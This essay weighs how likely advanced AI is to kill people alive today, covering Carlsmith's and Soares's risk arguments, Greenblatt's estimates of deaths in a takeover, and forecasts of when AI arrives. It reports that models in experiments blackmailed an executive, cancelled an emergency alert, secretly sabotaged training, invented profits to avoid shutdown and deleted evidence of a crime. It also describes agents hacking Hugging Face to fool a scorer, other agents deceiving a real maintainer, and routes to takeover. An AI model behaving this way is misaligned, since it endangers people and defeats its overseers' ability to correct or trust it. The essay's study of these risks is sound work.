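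He also expects people to learn from early failures. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. An AI system that stole money or seized infrastructure might lead to product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans. Such corrections could come too late if AI systems were speeding up AI development. They could also fail if careful developers kept losing business to careless ones.

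Soares expects little warning before an AI system gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He thinks the main obstacle is the quality of the system's thinking, since anyone with an internet connection can already obtain money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work. In his view, better thinking increases what a system can do in jumps. Getting 90 per cent of the way through designing a lethal nanomachine does not produce 90 per cent of the effect, and Soares could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. He therefore thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which AI systems could do trillions of dollars of damage but could not wipe out humanity.

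Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took years before any could cross the Atlantic. He found the example of the six-year-olds more persuasive than that of the nanomachine. But he also said that it is harder to tell a story of sudden victory without nanotechnology, engineered diseases and almost unlimited hacking. Soares answered that these, together with unknown physics and direct manipulation of human minds, were easily enough. Most technologies have improved gradually, which supports Carlsmith's view, but no earlier technology could research its own successor.

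### Carlsmith's premises and the 7.9 per cent figure

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
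| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

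He rounded the result to 5 per cent. The 7.9 per cent figure comes from leaving out the first row, so that the question becomes how dangerous such systems would be if people could build them by 2070:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

This number is Carlsmith's probability of existential catastrophe if it becomes possible to build systems of a particular kind, which need not match people at most intellectual work. Later writers have used it, not quite accurately, as the chance of human extinction once AGI exists. It is also out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises he had changed. If he left the 65 per cent unchanged, the conditional figure would now be above 15 per cent.

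Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also invited readers with different forecasts of AI progress to replace his 65 per cent. A reader who uses 95 per cent and keeps his other numbers gets 7.5 per cent.

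### Does multiplying premises mislead?

People who think the estimate is too low often blame the method. Most of us are reluctant to say we are almost certain of anything, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who gives every premise 50 per cent gets 12.5 per cent from an argument with three premises but only 1.6 per cent from one with six. It is also hard to judge the later premises as if the earlier ones had come true. If people had built power-seeking systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would know much more about how well the world copes, and most of what we had learned would be bad news. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, a laboratory could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

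Carlsmith acknowledged all of this in the report. He thought that scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two, and he restated the argument with fewer premises as a check. This check is weak because he deliberately adjusted his probabilities to make the versions agree. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5 per cent means being 95 per cent sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very confident.

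Soares wanted to reverse the argument by listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are several, multiplying their probabilities makes survival look unlikely, just as multiplication made catastrophe look unlikely before. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether the list is right, and that the items on Soares's list are not strictly necessary. People might survive even if AI arrived soon, and a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He also did not think that the technical difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon AI arrives, so learning about one need not raise the probability of disaster from the other.

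The method can also make the risk look too high. Carlsmith worried that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong in unforeseen ways. He mostly discussed AI with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were in that circle because they were worried about it. If they share a mistaken assumption, multiplying six numbers that all depend on it will not reveal the mistake. When several of the inputs could be much lower or higher, a few very pessimistic combinations also pull the average of the products above the risk that a typical combination gives. This is mildly reassuring, because the actual risk is probably below the average. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average, just as homeowners buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down.

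Still, the method explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Using Carlsmith's three-premise version, Soares gave 85 per cent to the systems becoming possible by 2070, 95 per cent to safe ones being much harder to build, and 95 per cent to unsafe ones causing a catastrophe. The product is 77 per cent, whereas Carlsmith got 5 per cent from the same premises. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures, and rearranging the premises will not settle that.

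### From losing power to dying

The last of Carlsmith's six premises concerns existential catastrophe, which everyone might survive, and none of the six is about death. He lists extinction as one way AI systems might disempower us. But he notes that they could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and that developers might train out a willingness to harm people directly without training out the pursuit of power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's, also ends with disempowerment and existential catastrophe. To estimate the risk of being killed, we have to replace the 95 per cent probability he gives the last premise with the share of living people who would die if AI systems disempowered humanity.

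*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities we can work to avoid. Such a list shows that there are routes to extinction, but not how likely a takeover is to follow one of them. To judge that, we need some idea of what the AI systems would gain by killing people and what they would lose by sparing them.

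Misaligned AIs might kill people to take control. Carlsmith mentions biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, and attacks on supplies of food, water and energy. The AIs might also go on killing afterwards, because survivors could rebel or build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, thinks that weaker systems would have more reason to kill, since a system with an overwhelming advantage could safely leave people alone. A takeover by AIs that were only just strong enough to succeed might therefore kill the most people.

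A failed attempt to disempower humanity could also kill a great many people, for example if an AI system released a pandemic. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate leaves these cases out. His figures give a 13.5 per cent chance of AI failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5.4 per cent chance of failures that go on to disempower humanity. They therefore imply about an 8 per cent chance of very costly failures that stop short of complete disempowerment. Some of these might kill nobody, but any that did kill people would count towards the risk to people alive today, even if humanity recovered completely.

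AI systems might also kill people by destroying the environment people need to survive. Greenblatt describes an industrial expansion so large that it boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this expansion. He considers it much less likely that the systems would actively want people dead.

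Yudkowsky and Soares think some outcome of this kind is practically certain. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares imagines a system that neither loves nor hates humanity. It makes tiny machines, lets them spread unnoticed until they are in every human bloodstream, and then kills everyone at the same moment. There would be no war that anyone might survive and no time to bargain. This scenario requires an AI system that is already far ahead of everyone when the conflict begins, the part of Soares's view that Carlsmith found least convincing.

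Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die, because sparing people would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month. Even a weak preference for sparing people, perhaps left over from training, might be enough. Someone else, such as aliens the AI systems expect to meet, might also offer them something in return for sparing us. Greenblatt includes trades between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. These are strange reasons to expect to survive, and he says he did not have time to discuss them in detail.

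For the expansion, he starts with about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the systems were in a great hurry, were racing each other, or gave sparing people too low a priority to act on it. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, mostly for the possibility that the motive is much stronger, he puts the chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

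Sparing people would take few resources, so an AI system with even a faint wish to be kind might spare them during its expansion. During a takeover, however, sparing them might make the system lose, and a faint wish to be kind would not outweigh that. Greenblatt therefore adds deaths from the takeover itself. If the expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Systems that actively want to kill people add perhaps a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Together with the risk from the expansion, these roughly make up his 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which adds another quarter of humanity on average and brings his overall estimate of expected deaths to about half of humanity.

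One commenter under the notes accepted much of this reasoning but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI systems would care about us even a little. The commenter argued that if developers can make a system care about people for their own sake, they have probably done well enough to prevent a takeover. A system that took over with a garbled version of that aim might prefer crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. If we use 10 to 15 per cent instead of Greenblatt's 85 per cent and assume the systems want to expand, most people die in roughly nine takeovers out of ten. The choice between "about half" and "nearly everyone" therefore depends heavily on a guess about the leftover motives of a system that does not exist. The commenter may be too quick to rule out partial success, since people care somewhat about gorillas and have kept some alive while clearing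 much of their forest. A reader commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* also put the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50 than to 99 per cent.

People might also survive by bargaining. Greenblatt suggests that an AI system could need human allies for a time, and that impatient systems would be more likely to accept a deal than to risk a takeover. Carlsmith considers people sharing power with misaligned systems they cannot defeat, but he doubts that this would be stable, because the systems would keep looking for ways to gain more. Such a deal lasts only as long as people have something to offer or threaten. But a deal that lasts forty years may be as good as a permanent one for somebody who is already fifty.

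Combining Greenblatt's guess with Carlsmith's original 5.4 per cent chance of disempowerment gives a risk of about 2.7 per cent that a given person now alive dies in this way. Assuming that the relevant systems become possible by 2070, that risk is about 4.2 per cent and the chance of extinction is about 2.1 per cent. The 7.9 per cent figure is therefore nearly twice this risk of death and almost four times this chance of extinction. The combination is crude, because the two men define disempowerment and takeover differently and some of the deaths could come long after 2070. Carlsmith's later estimate would also roughly double the results.

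Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews it makes little practical difference whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, since humanity would lose its future either way. For someone who counts only deaths among people now alive, the higher figure makes the risk 3.6 times as large. The argument from living people therefore depends much more on the share of people a takeover would kill than the older argument about humanity's future does, yet its advocates have examined that step least.

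### How much theory can settle

A reviewer for Lawfare concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares had left three questions open, and perhaps could not close them: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Reasoning can clarify how these questions are related, for example by showing that a system could kill people without hating them, or that an act of mercy that takes few resources might save people from an industrial expansion but not from a war. This is enough to answer the objection that the danger makes no sense. But reasoning does not establish how often such things would happen, and there have been no AI takeovers from which to estimate a frequency.

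Another reader, commenting on the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares, thought nobody could justify being confident, in either direction, about how hard it will be to align systems we do not yet know how to build. The reader took this as a reason not to be very confident of disaster, but it is equally a reason not to be very confident of safety. That much ignorance is consistent with a risk of a few per cent or considerably more, but not with the near-certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

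The theory is also hard to check against the systems we have. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, until it judged that open defiance was worth the risk. Good behaviour is then poor evidence of good aims. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in the reading list for *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes a critique of the book called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge in that title would be fair if the theory predicted only good behaviour followed by catastrophe, but it also has implications for today's systems. If training often produces unintended aims, some of these systems should have them, and since they are not yet very good at hiding things, researchers who set traps for them should sometimes find such aims.

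## Experiments on AI models and incidents with deployed systems

Anthropic reported a widely covered test of this kind in June 2025. It placed 16 language models, including its own Claude and systems from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated office jobs where they could read a fictional company's email and act without approval. Each model then received information that the company was about to replace it, that its instructions conflicted with the company's plans, or both. The researchers tested whether a model would do harm, without being asked to, in order to avoid replacement or achieve its goals. They called such behaviour agentic misalignment.

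### The trapped executive

In the best-known scenario, the model was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 did so in 12 per cent, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*.

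A more extreme version trapped the executive in a server room where the temperature and lack of oxygen would kill him. An emergency alert went out. The model could cancel alerts, but the company meant this only for drills, and the prompt explicitly forbade any other use. If help arrived, the executive would live and the model would be replaced. Most of the models cancelled the alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, and VentureBeat gives the highest rate as 94 per cent. GPT-4.5 wrote of a "clear strategic necessity" to stop the rescue.

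The experiment bears on death more directly than anything else in this literature, but the researchers called the set-up "extremely contrived", so the 94 per cent does not estimate how often a model would kill someone in a real workplace. They forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real office offers other options, such as arguing or asking a colleague. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because it has obviously been planted. They had seen no such harmful behaviour in real use, and the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

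Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the models were not just playing along with a story, and that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random, which weakens the comparison. Whatever led Claude to call one run real and another a test may also have affected what it did next.

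Anthropic wrote the models' goal into the prompt, so most of the study tests how far a model will go for an assigned goal and provides little evidence about whether training gives models hidden goals of their own. One variant of the blackmail test comes closer to testing for hidden goals. The researchers told models that a better system with the same objectives would replace them, so those objectives gave them no reason to resist. Some still turned to blackmail, and some wrote that "self-preservation is critical". They may have had some tendency to preserve themselves, or they may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, which would make the executive no safer.

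### Better training and harder tests

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 follow-up, says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that later training, mainly on ordinary conversations, failed to remove it. In one experiment, training on examples of models resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to 3 per cent.

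That result is encouraging for anyone who, like Carlsmith, thinks developers can train out much of the danger. But Anthropic evaluated its own models, and the perfect score is for blackmail, not for the scenario with the trapped executive. The company also concedes that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own initiative.

Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising a famous test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario in 48 runs and found only refusals, some of them cut off by a length limit. It recommends harder and less public scenarios.

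In one scenario built by Lynch and colleagues, a fictional AI laboratory is about to train away a model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent. The model being tested plays the agent running the training, which has already objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 11 of 20 runs. One other model took a single covert step, and the remaining ten took none in 200 runs, although several openly interfered without permission. Nobody had told Gemini to protect other models, so this is better evidence of an unintended aim than the original blackmail test. However, the scenario supplied the earlier objection, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures. The rates therefore show that such behaviour can recur, but not how often it would occur elsewhere.

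In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) independently tested 16 models in another scenario where a person's life is at stake. Rivasseau asked them to monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, meets the chief executive in the basement and then writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that he has taken care of the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the man's messages.

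Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each model and read all 160 responses himself. The models deleted messages in 105 responses, and in 85 of those they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence they were covering up. Seven models deleted messages in every run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

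Since the models were obeying an order, this test mostly shows what happens when the person in charge is a criminal, a danger outside the usual definition of misaligned AI. It still bears on whether AI systems would have scruples, a question raised by Thorstad's bank example. GPT-4o refused when Thorstad asked it to give people tumours, but GPT-4.1, from the same company, helped conceal an attack on a bleeding man in all ten runs. A model can evidently contain a great deal of information about human morality and still not act on it. But the four models that never complied show that developers can train such scruples into a system, at least for a situation as clear as this one.

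In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would harm society to avoid being shut down. They first gave four models a simulated job preparing a company's accounts and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately while the company made money. By the third year of losses, three invented profits in four out of five runs, and the fourth did so in two out of five.

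They then gave 20 models 1,000 short cases with two options, one ethical but likely to get the model shut down, the other harmful but good for its survival. Each model had to write a thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that it would supposedly keep to itself. In the inner thoughts, eight of the models chose the harmful option more than half the time. GPT-5-Chat chose it in 92.7 per cent of its inner thoughts but in under 1 per cent of the thoughts meant for users, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in either. The contrast is alarming if the inner thoughts reveal what the models would do, but asking a model for a secret thought may itself prompt it to write a sinister one. The invented profits are better evidence, because in that experiment the models had to act.

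### Hugging Face and the British tests

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that Hinton called a "little Chernobyl" began with cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages on a message board, reached the internet and attacked other companies' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

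The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's account of the damage mentions no injuries, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Many of the agents had test problems that were impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

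Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Others declined, and one called it "clearly unethical". Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation and also wrote the notes on takeover deaths, writes in his own summary of it (2026) that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

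METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators did not examine how far the break-in went, so the account of the damage comes from the companies involved.

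The second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 attempts at a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused.

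AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It inferred that the agent was trying to finish the exercise, but could not tell how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

Strictly speaking, neither case involved a deployed product, since OpenAI had not released its research model and AISI had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident closer to ordinary use. A volunteer for matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was nasty but came nowhere near threatening his life.

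### The sceptic's reading

A sceptic can explain most of this without supposing that AI systems are becoming dangerous to life. In the experiments, researchers wrote scenarios with one tempting way out and counted the models that took it. In the real incidents, people gave agents hacking tasks, removed the usual protections and sometimes made the tasks impossible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' internet access, but found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish too literally.

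Two points give the sceptic some support. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software set-up that ChatGPT normally uses. The damage so far has also been limited to stolen data, compromised servers and a rejected piece of code, despite years of warnings about human extinction.

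However, bad test design does not explain all of this behaviour. AISI says that some agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. It had not told them to leave third parties alone because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The theoretical argument never required malice, so it is little reassurance that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks. In Russell's example, the machine that gives everyone tumours is also trying to complete its task. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

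The sceptic is right that these results do not show how often such things would happen in normal use. But companies test their most capable models internally, sometimes without the full protections, before anyone else can use them. If the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, an accident inside a laboratory may be better evidence of it than the record of a chatbot with strong protections.

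### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for the first steps of the theoretical case. OpenAI found that the research model had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during training and that the training had rewarded it, so training could plausibly have produced the unwanted tendency in this case. Some agents then stopped working on their own problems and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. That looks like a modest version of what Bostrom predicted, in which systems pursue power because it helps them achieve something else. But the final aim was a good score on a test, and some agents refused to take part, which shows that not every system takes an available advantage.

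Carlsmith and Soares had also disagreed about whether the world would get useful warnings. OpenAI responded to this one by pausing some training of models intended for release, keeping its largest planned training run on hold and moving staff to safety work, much as Carlsmith expected people to do after early failures. Earlier signs were less useful, because although a team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what was going on.

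The incidents provide much less evidence about whether AI systems could win a conflict with humanity. The agents got past the defences of two technology companies, which is more than most people can do and would be useful in a takeover. But the incidents did not involve most of what a takeover requires. The agents did not have to keep control while governments and companies tried to take it back, or run power stations and factories without human help. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert.

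The only direct evidence about killing comes from simulations in which one person's life was at stake. In Anthropic's version, the model would be replaced if the executive lived. This resembles a takeover, during which sparing people might cause an AI system to lose, and it suggests that such pressure can override a model's concern for human life. The simulation does not test Greenblatt's more hopeful case, in which a system that has already won would give up almost nothing by sparing everyone. Cancelling one alarm also does not show an ability to kill millions of people.

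The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. For people worried about being killed, that is the most important question about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is hard to answer safely, because nobody can run a test in which real people might die, and a model may behave differently in a simulation if it recognises that the victims are imaginary.

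## Forecasts, expert surveys and the risk to one living person

Alexander's warning to readers under fifty relied on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, both within most of his readers' lifetimes.

To work out one person's chance of being killed, we need estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, how likely it is to lead to disaster, and what share of people would die in that disaster.

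### Newer forecasts of when AI will arrive

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that date as after it. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

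In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate this date from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

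5 months × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date in spring 2028. The starting point matters less than one might expect. If AI now makes programmers only 4 per cent faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is about two years later, in 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it by about as much.

Much of the evidence for fast doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a 1.25-fold speed-up and, seven months later, a fourfold one. Kokotajlo accepts that the staff probably exaggerate, but argues that they would have to be exaggerating more and more to explain the growth. The two figures are also different kinds of average, so the comparison is rough. Two other methods, which extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this agreement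 encouraging, but they chose the inputs to all three methods and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

Their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Even on that assumption, one of them, Brendan Halstead, puts the chance of an automated coder arriving at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group makes a separate forecast for AGI, which it defines as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work.

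Kokotajlo's dates have moved considerably. His April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over coding in 2027 and possibly destroying humanity by 2030. By January 2026, he and his co-authors expected fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their newest update, from November 2026, which is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

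The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of this change but worried that some people were overreacting. He gave a little under a 50 per cent chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027.

Forecasts that shift by several years twice within twelve months are imprecise, but Alexander's argument doesn't need much precision. Most people now alive can expect to see 2027, 2034 and probably 2052. The differences between these dates matter a great deal to anyone writing laws or planning research, but the argument that AI could kill people alive today is seriously weakened only if AGI may well come very late in the century or never.

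One large survey could support either view, because its dates depend on the question asked. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. When researchers were asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098.

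Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 46 in 2042 and would be 102 in 2098. The danger falls well within that person's lifetime on the first answer, but probably not on the second. The gap between the answers is surprising, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the wording may explain part of it.

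The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement.

### Why AI might take much longer

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. In Guardian comments relayed by HotNews, Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He said that AI would need many more skills useful in the complex real world for such a scenario to come true, and that he expected the world's "enormous inertia" to delay complete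 social change.

Some researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 per cent thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were sufficient. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, extrapolating the speed of programmers is a poor way to predict when it will come.

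But a breakthrough could come soon. In the same poll, 22 per cent said that AGI already exists and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. These groups make up two-thirds of the sample, so at least 18 per cent must have believed both that AGI takes a breakthrough and that it is here or close. Only 4 per cent said it would never come. The poll is small, and respondents may have understood AGI differently even though Cybernews gave them a definition. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term made more sense when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go.

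If the doubters are right and the chance of AGI within thirty years is 10 per cent instead of 50, an adult's risk of dying from it in that time would be a fifth as high, and probably lower still, since researchers would have longer to learn how to make AI safe. The danger would also shift from the listener to the listener's children, who could still be alive in 2090. This would weaken Yudkowsky's appeal to parents less than Alexander's appeal to people under fifty.

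Some risk would remain even if progress were slow, because a system might be dangerous long before it could do most human jobs. For example, it could be excellent at breaking into computers while still being poor at running a warehouse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some idea of how much slow progress would help. In a survey the institute ran in May and June 2026, experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent in the slow scenario and 5 per cent in the rapid one. Progress could be slow until 2030 and then speed up, so the 1 per cent may include some worlds in which AGI arrives in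 the 2040s.

Recent progress is the main reply to people with long timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software tasks whose results are easy to check. The tasks of this kind that AI completes half the time seem to take people around 20 times as long as the equivalent tasks on METR's standard tests. The author had expected about four times. But Redwood Research also argued, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true.

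AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. He added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the proof is correct, the claim that current methods can only rearrange what people already know is no longer plausible.

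However, these advances are in work where a computer can tell whether the answer is right. Redwood Research thinks that when tasks are chosen at random from the work inside AI companies, AI can handle only those a half or a third as long as in METR's tests. Nobody can check a plan for running a chemical plant or taking over a country the way a computer checks a proof. Recent progress is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that current methods are nearly exhausted than against Murray's point about unevenness.

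Evidence of AI systems improving themselves has a similar limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes programs that propose and test changes to their own code, including changes that make them better at making further changes. It cautions that these results do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

### What researchers were asked about extinction

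AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest survey, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

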